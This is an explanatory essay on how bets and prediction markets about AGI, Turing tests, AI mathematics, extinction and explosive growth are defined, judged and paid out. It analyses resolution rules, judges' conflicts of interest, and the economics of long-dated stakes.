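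In April 2025 dreev commented that a Google DeepMind paper defined AGI well and that traders needed to choose one of its thresholds. Manifold's automatic summary turned this into a firm statement that the definition "will be based on" the paper. Dreev had already put a warning above the summaries telling traders not to believe them.

Dreev had bet heavily on "no" in the RemNi series and intended to trade in the governing market too. This is a serious conflict of interest, though dreev disclosed it, promised to explain any decision and offered to let someone else make the final ruling if necessary. One trader sold their shares because they didn't want to bet on judgment calls. Another objected to a creator trading while changing the criteria, and stayed out.

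### Agreement among experts

A market can instead rely on expert opinion. The 2025 "weak AGI" market on Manifold referred to the Metaculus question but added that industry experts had to agree. When traders asked what would happen if nobody ran the tests, its creator replied that the market would resolve "yes" only if the creator believed a system qualified and a majority of industry experts agreed. The creator admitted that this majority was "a vague measure" and promised to use common sense.

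The trader who bet 500 mana on "no" because of Montezuma's Revenge may therefore have relied on a test that didn't matter. Another trader asked what would happen if experts called an AI weak AGI even though AI had not solved the game, and got no clear answer.

The creator also bet on "no", expecting AI to reach weak AGI but doubting that experts would recognise it. In March 2025 the price was 29%, with 268 traders. Some of them may have had the same doubt, so 29% isn't necessarily their estimate of what AI would be able to do.

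One trader objected to the choice of experts, comparing it to asking a car salesman how good the car is. Manifold's *Will AI be officially recognized as 'AGI'* partly addresses this by requiring a consensus of independent experts, along with a major laboratory's official announcement, before 2028. It also mentions benchmarks and a Turing test, so its creator would still have to resolve any conflict between them.

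### A company's word

A company's announcement of AGI is easier to check than a system's general ability or a consensus that AGI exists. Traders only have to predict what the company will say, and the company may define AGI however it likes. But somebody still has to decide who speaks for the company and what counts as a claim of AGI.

Manifold's *Will OpenAI claim that it has achieved AGI in 2025?* could resolve YES based on a claim by a top executive, such as Sam Altman or Greg Brockman. One trader expected no claim for a few years because of the $100 billion profit threshold in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft. Another replied that OpenAI only had to claim AGI, whether or not it met the contract's definition.

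Manifold's *AI Singularity (props)* has stricter rules, and an AI program manages the market. When a trader asked what counted as announcing AGI, the program rewrote the options. They now require an authorised representative to claim explicitly that the company has achieved AGI, through an official channel such as a blog, press release or verified account. The company's own definition of AGI applies.

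The same rewrite created a contradiction in an option about an international agreement to restrict AI research. The program's explanation required any two of eight major powers to sign, but the new title required the United States and China. An agreement between Britain and France would satisfy the explanation but not the title.

A market by a user called firstuserhere also counted a "hint" of AGI from OpenAI. Manifold's *Will OpenAI hint at [read description] or claim to have AGI* explains that OpenAI could hint at AGI by excluding a system from Microsoft's licences, since its terms with Microsoft covered only pre-AGI technology. Firstuserhere then deleted the account. A trader in the Manifold discussion worried that OpenAI might invoke the clause just to escape the contract, and did not know how literally the new judges would read it. The trader suggested that Manifold auction off abandoned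 markets.

Real-money contracts use shorter rules. Polymarket pays "yes" if OpenAI or an official representative announces by 31 December 2026 that it has created AGI. Struct's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027* gives the full rule, which relies mainly on official information from the company but also allows "a consensus of credible reporting". According to ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?*, the rule has no tie-break if those sources disagree. Polymarket uses a system called UMA, in which an approved person proposes the result, which stands unless someone challenges it. Holders of UMA's cryptocurrency vote on disputes.

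The Kalshi contract shown in Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* resolves to "yes" if OpenAI announces that it has "attained AGI" by the chosen date. The outcome is "verified from OpenAI", and the rule does not mention press reports.

No lab made a qualifying claim in 2025, and Metaculus' *Major AI lab claims to have created AGI in 2025*, which had 107 forecasters, resolved "no". Struct's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI in 2025* covers Polymarket's earlier contract, whose "yes" shares sold for a tenth of a cent in the last trades. About 1,000 people had traded $358,000 on that contract, compared with 504 people and $78,000 on the 2026 contract by June. Manifold traders in the general series were similarly doubtful by November 2025, giving AGI a 1.1% chance of arriving before 2026.

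The table gives the latest available prices for later dates, all from before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. It includes Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2028?* and *Will we get AGI before 2029?*, and a much smaller Manifold market, *Will AI achieve AGI (Artificial General Intelligence) by 2030?*, which has its own list of conditions. "Before 2027" means by the end of 2026.

| What must happen | Deadline | Price of "yes" | Traders | Date of price | Platform |
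|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI under RemNi's definition | Before 2027 | 3% | 309 | May 2026 | Manifold |
| AGI under RemNi's definition | Before 2028 | 15% | 305 | May 2026 | Manifold |
| AGI under RemNi's definition | Before 2029 | 29% | 249 | April 2026 | Manifold |
| One system meets a separate list of conditions | Before 2030 | 50% | 10 | May 2026 | Manifold |
| A lab announces AGI and independent experts agree | Before 2028 | 12% | 15 | May 2026 | Manifold |
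| OpenAI announces AGI | Before 2027 | 12% | 10 (all options) | March 2026 | Manifold |
| OpenAI announces AGI | Before 2027 | 12% | 504 | June 2026 | Polymarket, from ClearMarket and Struct |
| OpenAI announces AGI | Before 2027 | 15% | – | April 2026 | Kalshi, from Solflare |
| OpenAI announces AGI | Before 2028 | 26% | – | April 2026 | Kalshi, from Solflare |
| OpenAI announces AGI | Before 2030 | 44% | – | April 2026 | Kalshi, from Solflare |

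### Did Huang or Brockman announce AGI?

Two statements in 2026 came close to what these markets describe. One came in March, when Jensen Huang said "I think we've achieved AGI", applying Lex Fridman's test of whether AI could build a billion-dollar company. Kahn reports that later in the same interview, Huang put the odds of 100,000 AI agents building Nvidia at "zero percent".

In September, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman presented GPT-6 Astra to the press. The technology writer M.G. Siegler quotes a report of the briefing in which Brockman called it "not unreasonable" to feel that "we are now in the AGI era". When asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI, Brockman replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and was now a "mission concept or spiritual concept". He ended with "Welcome to the AGI era." Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered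 the AGI era* also reports Brockman's guess that people would eventually date the creation of AGI to "about this time", and perhaps to Astra.

Huang's claim would fail under RemNi's definition, because a system that can build a start-up but has no chance of building Nvidia can't do everything a human mind can do. Traders seem to have ignored him, since Manifold's price for AGI before 2027 fell from 5% in February to 3% in May. One trader had also linked to a February article in Nature arguing that AI already had human-level intelligence, but that didn't raise the price either.

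Brockman has a better case, because Astra is a real system whose maker announced it publicly. The moderators would still have to decide for themselves whether it learns from experience as a person does, and dreev's market would first require that employers prefer it for nearly all remote work. Brockman's suggestion about how people will see Astra in a few years also raises a timing problem. If the market resolves "no" in January 2027 and most experts decide in 2029 that Astra was AGI, the traders who bought "yes" will probably still have lost.

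The expert-agreement market closed before Huang or Brockman spoke, but neither man's claim had the majority of experts that the market's creator wanted. Both are industry experts, but they are only two people, and both have products to sell. Few researchers accept the definition Huang used, and Live Science reports that independent researchers attributed Astra's record scores to heavy prompt optimisation rather than general intelligence.

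Announcement markets are the most likely to resolve YES on a statement like Brockman's. Huang's remark would not count in a market about OpenAI, and in a market about any company, traders could dispute whether his "we" meant Nvidia or the whole industry. Brockman clearly qualifies as a representative of OpenAI, and he said of AGI, "I do think we're there." That statement would probably have satisfied the rule of the 2025 market that named him as an example, had he made it a year earlier.

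The 2026 rules are stricter. The AI-managed market requires an explicit claim, and Polymarket requires an announcement that OpenAI "has created" an AGI. A trader holding "yes" could cite "I do think we're there" and Brockman's position at the company. A trader holding "no" could reply that he gave a personal opinion and did not make a formal declaration when asked about one. The "no" argument is stronger, particularly on Kalshi, where OpenAI itself is the source. No market appears to have paid out on either man's words.

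Brockman's answer also affects an older kind of market. Manifold's *Which events will happen before AGI is released (Hendrycks definition >95%)?* gave a 24% chance that OpenAI would first declare AGI "in the manner legally relevant" to its agreement with Microsoft. If AGI no longer triggers anything in that agreement, OpenAI may be unable to make such a declaration, even if its executives say that AGI has arrived.

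### Money tied up until 2030

A trader can be sure that a price is wrong and still have little reason to correct it. In April 2026, a "no" share in the market for AGI before 2029 cost 0.71 mana and would pay 1 mana in January 2029 if AGI had not arrived. For someone certain of "no", that is a return of about 13.5% a year. A skilled trader who can make 30% a year on short-term markets about elections or model releases will do better there.

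With real money, the same calculation gives a rough minimum price for "yes". Suppose a trader is certain that OpenAI will not announce AGI before 2030, and could earn 5% a year elsewhere. In April 2026, a dollar to be paid at the end of 2029 was worth about 83 cents to this trader, who would pay no more than that for a "no" share. The price of "yes" could therefore stay at 17% even if everyone knew the event would not happen, unless the platform paid interest on the stakes. The wait for payment also lowers very high prices, so it pushes both extremes toward the middle.

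The wait for a payout can't explain the whole price of "yes". On Polymarket in June, with only 211 days remaining, the same trader would have bought "no" until "yes" fell to about 3%, but "yes" stood at 12%. The difference probably reflected both a real chance of an announcement and the risk that the judges would accept a vague one.

Manifold has at times lent traders back part of the mana they had invested, so less of it was tied up while they waited. If it lent back half of the 0.71 mana without interest, the return for a trader certain of "no" would rise from 13.5% to about 25% a year. The trader could spend the loan on "no" in the markets for 2030 and 2031. But if AGI arrived in 2028, all of these bets would lose, and the trader would still owe the loan.

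Another proposed remedy is a chain of one-year markets, each paying out according to the next one's price. Traders would get their money every January, but most would be predicting what other traders will think in a year. Only the last market would depend on AGI itself.

In a small market, the price may reflect one or two people's opinions. The 50% for AGI by 2030 came from ten people who had traded 291 mana in total, while trading in the market for AGI before 2027 had reached about 230,000 mana. Real-money markets can be small too. Polymarket's contract on an OpenAI announcement had about $9,000 available to trade against in June, whereas The Information reported in late 2025 that bets on OpenAI's latest model had reached nearly $10 million in a week.

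### Betting on the judge

Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* explains that prediction-market traders have a rude name for someone who predicts an event correctly but loses on a technicality. Experienced traders try to avoid this by considering how the judge will rule as well as whether the event will happen. The creator of the weak AGI market openly did this, betting that experts would refuse to recognise an AI that the creator thought would qualify.

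Judges may also have affected prices in the general series. *Forecasting AGI*, an analysis from early 2025, found that Manifold traders gave about an even chance of AGI before 2028. By May 2026 the price under RemNi's definition was 15%. In the discussion of Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2027?*, one trader attributed a similar fall to fading excitement about OpenAI's o3 model. Someone then noticed that the price had started to fall before o3 was released, and another trader suggested that people had realised RemNi was gone. This trader expected the moderators, who would now resolve the market, to be "predictably more conservative".

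If the second explanation is right, part of the fall occurred because some traders changed their minds about who would judge AGI. A reader who saw only the graph might mistake this for growing skepticism about AGI itself.

The prices are more useful when compared with one another. The markets for 2027, 2028 and 2029 use the same definition and moderators, so strict judging would lower all their prices. The gap between "before 2027" at 3% and "before 2028" at 15% suggests that traders gave AGI about a 12% chance of being judged to have arrived in 2027. The same calculation gives about 14% for 2028. These figures are rough, because traders in the later market have to wait longer and one price is a month older. But they show that traders did not concentrate their expectations on one year.

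In spring 2026, Kalshi traders gave a 15% chance that OpenAI would announce AGI before 2027, while Manifold traders gave only a 3% chance to AGI from any company under RemNi's definition. The two groups of traders are different, and only those on Kalshi risk real money, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that many expected OpenAI to claim AGI before Manifold's moderators would agree.

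## Bets settled by a conversation test or by one expert's verdict

Traders in Manifold's AGI markets often have to guess how a judge will rule. Two pairs of bettors, wagering privately on narrower questions, handled this problem in opposite ways. In 2002 Mitchell Kapor and Ray Kurzweil agreed on detailed rules for a Turing test, including the length of each interview. In March 2025 the mathematician Daniel Litt and the AI entrepreneur Tamay Besiroglu agreed that Litt himself would decide who had won their bet. Kapor and Kurzweil's bet runs until the end of 2029, and nobody appears to have held the test yet. Litt conceded in August 2026, more than three years early.

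### Twenty-four hours of interviews

Kapor bet that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. If he wins, the $20,000 at stake goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group he co-founded. If Kurzweil wins, it goes to the Kurzweil Foundation.

Each man published his reasons on Long Bets. Kapor argued that people learn mainly by living in a body among other people, and that much of what they know has never been written down, so a machine that learned from books would fail against a smart judge determined to expose it. Kurzweil expected scientists to scan the brain in ever finer detail, copy its methods and then educate the resulting machine. He also thought no set of tricks could pass a properly designed test without human-level intelligence. The language models that might now win the bet for Kurzweil learned mostly from text, which Kapor said would not work, and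 their developers did not copy a scanned brain.

Under the rules, which Kurzweil drew up in consultation with Kapor, a three-person committee controls the test. Kurzweil and Kapor each have a seat and choose the third member together. If they can't agree, the Long Now Foundation, which administers the bet, picks someone with a "middle ground" position. The committee then appoints three judges and three human competitors whom the judges don't know.

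Each judge exchanges text messages with the computer and with each of the three people, for two hours apiece. That makes eight hours per judge, 24 hours per trial, and at least 72 hours for a full session, which has at least three trials. All four candidates try to seem human and may lie about their lives. Kurzweil pointed out that this makes the test harder for the computer, which must invent a whole life story, while the people can talk about their own.

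The computer must meet two conditions to pass. At least two of the three judges must say it is human. Each judge also ranks the four candidates from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human), and the computer's median rank must equal or exceed the median ranks of at least two of the human candidates.

Suppose the people are Ana, Ben and Cleo. The table shows the results of two possible trials, with the three judges' ranks in order.

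| | Trial 1: ranks | Trial 1: median | Trial 2: ranks | Trial 2: median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer | 3, 2, 1 | 2 | 1, 2, 1 | 1 |
| Ana | 4, 3, 4 | 4 | 4, 3, 2 | 3 |
| Ben | 2, 1, 3 | 2 | 3, 4, 3 | 3 |
| Cleo | 1, 4, 2 | 2 | 2, 1, 4 | 2 |
| Judges who call the computer human | 2 of 3 | – | 3 of 3 | – |
| Result | Pass | – | Fail | – |

In the first trial, the computer passes because it fools two judges and its median rank ties with Ben's and Cleo's. In the second, it fools all three judges but fails because they find Ana, Ben and Cleo more convincing.

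A computer that the judges could not tell from the people could still easily fail. The judges would in effect rank the four candidates at random. Assuming each judge calls the lowest-ranked candidate a machine, the computer would pass a trial about 56% of the time. The figure is slightly above half because the computer has to finish in the top two of four and wins ties.

The rules do not specify how many of the three trials the computer has to pass. The perfect impostor's chance of success is about 92% if it has to pass at least one, 59% if at least two, and 18% if all three. The committee writes the detailed procedures, so it will presumably have to choose the number.

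The definition of a human could also cause problems. Judges and competitors must be people without machine-enhanced intelligence, and the rules list an external computer as one example of an enhancement. Read literally, this might exclude anyone who uses a chatbot every day at work. Kapor and Kurzweil can agree to change a rule that proves unfair or infeasible.

### GPT-4.5 against real people

*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) is the best-known evidence that a machine can already pass some kind of Turing test. In each game, an interrogator chatted with a person and an AI system at the same time for five minutes, then had to say which was the person. The researchers registered their plans in advance and ran 1,023 games with two groups, undergraduates and people recruited through the research site Prolific.

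When researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to adopt a humanlike persona, interrogators picked it over the real person as the human in 73% of games. Without the persona, its rate fell to 36%, according to PsyPost's *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*. The rate was 21% for GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and 23% for ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s.

ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, scored low enough to show that the interrogators were doing more than guessing. But almost one in four still judged it more human than a person, so they were not experts.

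Bergen suggested that the models can appear human but may be less able to work out how to do so on their own. This matters little for Kurzweil's side of the bet, because the rules don't prohibit instructions on how to appear human. Whoever enters a computer could write a character for it in advance, including a childhood and a job.

Particle News' *Study finds GPT-4.5 can be mistaken for a human* reports that a later replication with 15-minute games included GPT-5, which interrogators took for the human 59.3% of the time. That is slightly above chance, and chance is enough to pass a Turing test because it means the interrogators could not tell the model from a person. GPT-5's lead over real people was smaller than GPT-4.5's had been in five-minute games, but the model and the length had both changed, so the comparison can't show how much the extra ten minutes helped the interrogators.

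*The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) reports much worse results for an older model, ChatGPT-4, which interrogators correctly identified as the machine in nine of ten tests. The paper recommends longer conversations, with voice and video as well as text, to expose weaknesses that a short chat can hide. Ten tests of an old model are weak evidence about what the best systems could do in 2026. There appears to be no published two-hour test of a 2026 model with expert judges.

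### Why five minutes can't settle the bet

The median game in Jones and Bergen's experiment contained eight messages. At the same pace, a two-hour interview would contain about 190. Suppose a model writes half of the messages, and each of its messages has a 1% chance of giving it away. It would go undetected in 96% of the short games but only 38% of the long interviews.

A skilled judge could also use the extra time to check whether a candidate's answers are consistent. If the candidate mentions a brother in the first ten minutes, the judge can ask an hour later who looked after their mother when she was ill, and compare the answers. The judge can also ask about a smell or an embarrassing moment, and return to anything that sounded rehearsed. Jones and Bergen acknowledged that longer tests or expert interrogators might be harder for the models.

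Current models can keep track of very long texts, so they might have little trouble remembering an invented brother. They may find it harder to spend two hours at a time hiding knowledge and skills that the person they claim to be wouldn't have. A judge will become suspicious if a candidate who claims to be a plumber answers detailed questions about medieval law, organic chemistry and Finnish grammar.

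People have mistaken a short test for the one that settles the bet before. In 2014 the chatbot Eugene Goostman fooled 33% of the judges in five-minute conversations at a University of Reading competition, where the pass mark was 30%. The Daily Dot asked whether Kapor now owed Kurzweil $20,000. Kurzweil would have won the bet, but he found the chatbot lacking and posted a transcript of a conversation with it. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), he expected a long period of dubious claims that computers had passed.

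### Nobody has scheduled the test

As of December 2026, no formal session appears to have been announced. Kurzweil could call for one at any time, but he would have to choose the computer and find the money. The Long Now Foundation does not have to run more than two sessions before the final one in 2029. Kurzweil has a good reason to wait, since a failure would use up one of these chances and the models keep improving.

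Kapor has no reason to hurry either, because he wins unless a computer passes before the end of 2029, no matter how many people believe by then that one could. The rules provide for a final session in 2029 but don't cover what happens if the committee fails to organise it, though on a literal reading Kapor would win.

Forecasts from 2025 suggest that prices may already reflect some traders' doubts that anyone will hold the test in time, even if those traders expect AI to be good enough to pass. Metaculus' *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020), with 524 forecasters, gave Kurzweil an 85% chance. Manifold's *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?*, which pays out only on an announcement by the foundation, stood at 60%. Two similar Manifold markets, listed beside *Which AI model will first pass the Longbets version*, stood at 52% and 55%.

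The Metaculus figure also looks high compared with the forecasts on a separate question on the site, about when an AI would first pass a long, informed and adversarial Turing test. The median forecast was April 2029, which implies only a little more than a 50% chance before 2030. The two questions have different forecasters and rules, but Kapor and Kurzweil's test is also long and adversarial, and a particular committee has to organise it.

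### A bet on number theory

Litt works on algebraic geometry and number theory at the University of Toronto. On 9 March 2025 he mocked what he saw as exaggerated claims about AI, joking on social media that it would soon smell flowers for people, and then be the flower too. In the discussion that followed, he said models would probably be doing high-quality mathematical research within a couple of decades. Besiroglu co-founded Mechanize, which builds training environments for AI. He expected such research sooner and proposed a bet.

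Besiroglu staked $250 and Litt staked $750. Litt therefore needed a 75% chance of winning to break even, while Besiroglu needed 25%.

Besiroglu (2025) set out the terms for traders on Manifold in *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k*. The best AI models had until March 2030 to become able to write number theory papers as good as those the Annals of Mathematics published in 2025. They had to do the research on their own, without detailed mathematical guidance, and spend no more than $100,000 on computing per paper. Litt, whose judgment would decide the result, later described the budget as a rough estimate of what it costs to have a top mathematician produce such a paper.

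The test did not require publication, which avoided a long wait for referees and any dispute over whether the journal would accept a machine's work, so Litt had to compare an AI's papers with the journal's himself.

He explained in the market's discussion that the bet was about an ability, so AI would have to produce such papers repeatedly. He made an exception for an extraordinary result, saying that traders should expect a "yes" if an AI proved the Riemann hypothesis on its own. He was less sure what to do if models could write great papers in some parts of number theory but not in others. He intended to favour Besiroglu in an unclear case.

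One trader warned that a company might claim an autonomous result while concealing a lot of human help, because companies stood to gain so much from apparent progress. Even an honest expert might not be able to detect this. Litt could judge a paper's quality by reading it, but he would have to rely on the company's records or its word to know how the AI had produced it.

Around the beginning of 2026, the market price stood at 63%, with 293 traders. One trader had put the chance in single digits because publicly available models kept making serious mistakes on questions that were at all unusual.

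### Why Litt conceded early

In a February 2026 essay quoted by Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026), Litt wrote that he now expected to lose the bet. He thought he had misjudged both existing models and those about to appear. But he still asked whether a model could invent a new technique, make an interesting definition, ask the right question, or invent something like a scheme, a basic object in modern algebraic geometry. He admitted that inventing something like a scheme was a high bar for people too.

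On 1 August OpenAI announced ten results in mathematics and theoretical computer science from an internal version of Astra. It had chosen problems where nobody had made progress on the main result for at least a decade. According to Machina Nova's *AI proved a 27-year-old conjecture wrong*, the model constructed the first explicit non-sofic group, settling a question open since 1999. A group is a mathematical description of symmetry, and a non-sofic group is one that finite sets of rearrangements cannot approximate. The model also disproved Connes's rigidity conjecture, which concerns whether certain groups can be recovered from algebras built out of them, and resolved three of Paul Erdős's problems.

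Litt conceded within about a week. He told Be Giant that no AI had yet met the condition, but that he expected one to do so very soon.

He said he had been wrong because models had improved faster than he expected and had become good at mathematics in a different way. In 2025 they already knew far more than any mathematician but seemed to lack the abilities needed to use that knowledge. They acquired some of those abilities more easily than he had expected, and did not need others because their superhuman strengths made up for the lack.

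Litt had also assumed that an AI able to write one Annals paper could write any of them. By August he thought this was "definitely not true". The models' best work covered "a fairly small sliver of what mathematicians do", and they still lacked many skills that people use. This resembles the unclear case he described in 2025, in which he promised to lean toward Besiroglu.

OpenAI's announcement alone would not have met the terms, because the non-sofic group and Connes's conjecture are not number theory and it did not show that Astra could produce such work whenever asked. Cost was less of an obstacle. Willison (2026) notes in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that OpenAI put the cost at under $2,000 per problem but did not report how many attempts had failed. If every attempt cost $2,000, the model could fail 49 times for each success and still average $100,000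 per successful paper.

Three months after Litt conceded, Claude and Alpöge proved the theorem he had given as an example in 2025 (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). A strict judge might still have objected to Alpöge's part in the work, but by December there was much less reason than in August to think Litt had conceded too soon.

The small stakes probably made it easier for Litt to concede. If he thought he still had a 2% chance of winning, continuing the bet would have been worth $20 to him, since the difference between winning $250 and losing $750 is $1,000. With stakes a thousand times larger, the same chance would have been worth $20,000, and he might have waited until March 2030.

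His concession settled the debt between the two men, but a trader who had bet "no" on Manifold could still object that Litt himself said the condition had not been met. Litt's verdict will also decide a separate $1,000 bet at the end of 2030. For that bet, he will need to judge what AI has done rather than rely on his August 2026 forecast.

### When the judge is also a bettor

Litt had an obvious conflict of interest, since he would win $250 if he ruled "no" and lose $750 if he ruled "yes." If he had ruled in 2030 that a borderline paper fell short of the Annals' standard, Besiroglu would have had no one to appeal to and might reasonably have wondered whether the money influenced the decision.

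The same conflict made Litt's actual decision more convincing, because he ruled against his own side. He knew the subject, had doubted that AI would succeed in time, and lost money by conceding that he had been wrong. If Besiroglu had been the judge and had declared victory in August, his verdict would have been much weaker evidence because it favored his own side, and skeptics could have pointed out that no qualifying paper existed.

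Litt's promise to favour Besiroglu in unclear cases also reduced the conflict. On Manifold, dreev had bet heavily on "no" in the AGI series and promised to err toward disbelief in the market that now governs the series. Doubtful cases there would favour dreev's own bet, even if dreev sincerely believes that caution is the right policy.

Kapor and Kurzweil had less need to trust each other, because neither can decide the result alone and the judges won't know which candidate is the computer until they have voted. This protection also means that evidence from outside the official test doesn't count, however strong it becomes. Even if a model fooled experts in a hundred private two-hour interviews, Kurzweil would still need a committee, three judges and three human competitors before he could win.

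Kapor could presumably concede to the foundation, as Litt did to Besiroglu, though the rules have no provision for this. He would first have to decide that a result short of the official test was good enough. The final session is planned for 2029 and there is no penalty for waiting, so he has little reason to decide early.

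## Bets on economic upheaval or human extinction, and how they are paid

When Litt conceded, he owed Besiroglu $750, which Besiroglu could spend. People who bet on much larger effects of AI can't rely on receiving winnings that are useful to them. An AI boom might make everyone so rich that the winnings hardly matter, a collapse might leave the loser unable to pay, and someone who correctly bet that AI would kill everyone couldn't collect.

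### Paying the pessimist first

In bets on human extinction, the optimist usually pays at the start, because the pessimist couldn't collect after winning. The pessimist can use the money in the meantime and pays back a larger sum if humanity survives.

The economist Bryan Caplan made the best-known bet of this kind with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who has long warned that AI could destroy humanity. In January 2017, Caplan (2017) announced that he had sent Yudkowsky $100. Yudkowsky must pay him $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI that does not share human goals has ended the world before 1 January 2030. Caplan's money would double in just under 13 years:

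yearly return = 2^(1/13) − 1 ≈ 5.5% above inflation

Caplan gave the same figure, and said he saw the bet mainly as one on real interest rates staying below 5.5%.

Under the bet's terms, Caplan wins if any biological humans are still "running around" on the Earth's surface. He also wins if someone deliberately uses an AI under their control to end the world. If Caplan dies in some ordinary way, Yudkowsky owes the money to Caplan's heirs.

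Yudkowsky warned readers not to treat the bet as a firm forecast. He had lost two bets of several thousand dollars each in 2016, while Caplan kept winning his. Yudkowsky wanted to "exploit" Caplan's record by having him bet on the world's survival.

Vasco Grilo, a donor in the effective altruism movement, made a much larger bet with Greg Colbourn in 2024. Colbourn thought AGI was at most five years away and would have about a 90% chance of causing doom. Grilo (2024), in *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, put the yearly risk of human extinction at one in ten million. He transferred €10,000 to PauseAI, a campaign group that Colbourn supports. If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, they must pay €20,000, adjusted for inflation, to Grilo or an organisation he chooses. The payment is due in January 2028, and Grilo wants it to go to animal welfare.

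The inflation adjustment keeps the repayment at about twice the original value. The adjustment is approximate because Grilo and Colbourn used American consumer prices for a sum in euros.

Grilo counts the term as 3.67 years, so if Colbourn repays, Grilo earns 2^(1/3.67) − 1, or about 20.8% a year above inflation. Ignoring interest, Colbourn breaks even if the chance of doom is 50%, since he receives €10,000 for certain and would then have an even chance of paying back €20,000.

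Interest lowers that figure. Grilo assumed that global shares would return 5% a year after inflation. At that rate, €20,000 due in 3.67 years is worth about €16,700 today. Colbourn breaks even if his chance of having to pay is 10,000 / 16,700, or 60%, which means a 40% chance of doom. In general:

break-even chance of doom = 1 − A(1 + r)^t / B

Here A is the sum paid at the start, B is the repayment before inflation, r is the yearly real return and t is the number of years.

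Caplan made another such bet in 2026, paying Colbourn $250 in return for $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world survives to 1 January 2030 (Caplan 2026, *Another End-of-the-World Bet*). He thought this a much better deal for himself than his bet with Yudkowsky, because his money would double in under four years. He said people worried about AI should also consider it a better deal for them, since AI had advanced faster than most people expected.

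| Bet | Term | Yearly real return if repaid | Break-even chance of doom without interest | Break-even with 5% real interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan–Yudkowsky | Just under 13 years | 5.5% | 50% | 6% |
| Grilo–Colbourn | 3.67 years | 20.8% | 50% | 40% |
| Caplan–Colbourn | Under 4 years | More than 19% | 50% | At least 39% |

Yudkowsky, in one bet, and Colbourn, in two, promised to pay back double what they received. Yudkowsky could accept those terms with far less pessimism because he had 13 years to repay. At 5% interest, $100 grows to about $189 in that time, so repaying $200 costs him little more than an ordinary loan would.

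Colbourn's odds look close to fair by his own estimates. In the comments on Grilo's post, he gave about a 50% chance that doom would spare him from repaying, and about a 50% chance that humanity would last beyond five years. If the risk were spread evenly over those five years, the chance of doom during the term of the bet would be 40%, which is his break-even point.

### Why not take out a loan?

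In a comment on Caplan's 2017 post, the economist Scott Sumner asked how the bet with Yudkowsky differed from any other loan, since a borrower doesn't have to repay a mortgage after the end of the world either. His answer was that the bet put two prominent intellectuals on record.

Zach Stein-Perlman made the same point against Colbourn. At 10% a year, a €10,000 loan would cost about €14,200 to repay after 3.67 years, well below the €20,000 plus inflation that he owes Grilo. If the world ended first, he would owe nothing in either case. The loan would therefore be cheaper however likely he thought doom was, so a minimum probability of doom can't be inferred from his acceptance of the bet, as it could from Dana's.

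Colbourn replied that banks wouldn't lend to him because he had no stable income. He could borrow against cryptocurrency at about 10%, but the rate might rise and he could lose his collateral. He bet mainly for publicity, to show that he took the danger seriously. He also thought money given to PauseAI in 2024 would do far more good than twice as much in 2028.

Asking for security, as a lender or an optimist might, defeats the purpose of the bet. If Colbourn had €20,000 to lock away as a guarantee, he could have given €10,000 of it to PauseAI himself and kept the rest. Without security, Grilo has to trust someone who thinks there is a good chance he will die before the debt is due. One reader argued that such a person might reasonably spend everything on preventing doom and worry about their reputation later. Colbourn rejected this, saying that people who damage a common good for short-term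 gain had caused the danger from AI.

Grilo needed to recover only 60% of the repayment on average to match his 5% return from shares, and he expected to recover 90%.

Caplan said in 2026 that he had never met an AI pessimist who claimed to be borrowing heavily to enjoy their last years. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish apply a similar argument to whole economies. If people expected extinction or explosive growth, they would have less reason to save, and real interest rates would rise. The three found that markets were "decisively rejecting" transformative AI within ten years, and suggested that anyone who disagreed could borrow cheaply. Borrowing is easier for a wealthy investor than for someone in Colbourn's position.

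### The $300,000 growth bet

On 15 and 16 August 2026, five people agreed on X to bet on whether AI would cause explosive economic growth in the United States. The philosopher William MacAskill, the AI researcher Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen staked $60,000 on fast growth. The economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho staked $240,000 against it.

The wager consists of three separate bets at 4 to 1, so MacAskill, Albanie and Cohen each break even at a 20% chance of winning.

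| Fast growth | Stake | No fast growth | Stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacAskill | $10,000 | Moll | $40,000 |
| Albanie | $25,000 | Ho | $100,000 |
| Cohen | $25,000 | Ho | $100,000 |

*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), the bettors' summary of their terms, uses the Bureau of Economic Analysis's quarterly figures for real (inflation-adjusted) GDP per person. MacAskill's side wins if the figure for any quarter up to the end of 2033 is at least 15% above the highest figure for any quarter that ended at least a year earlier.

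The peak rule, which Moll posted during the negotiations, prevents a recovery from a recession from counting as explosive growth. If GDP per person stood at a record 100 at the end of 2028, fell to 85 a year later and recovered to 99 by the end of 2030, it would have grown by 16.5% in the last year but still be below its old peak. MacAskill's side would need it to reach 115, about 35% above the previous year's low.

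MacAskill proposed that "per person" should count only human beings. If official statistics started to include AI systems in the population, they could understate growth in output per human. For example, suppose output rises by 20% in a year and the human population stays at 350 million, but statisticians add 50 million AI systems to the count. Output per counted "person" would rise by only 5%. Under MacAskill's rule, the bettors would still divide by 350 million and record growth of 20%.

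The fast-growth side can win early. If the BEA's figures for the second quarter of 2030 meet the condition, Moll and Ho must pay then. They can't win until the BEA first publishes its estimate for the last quarter of 2033, probably in early 2034.

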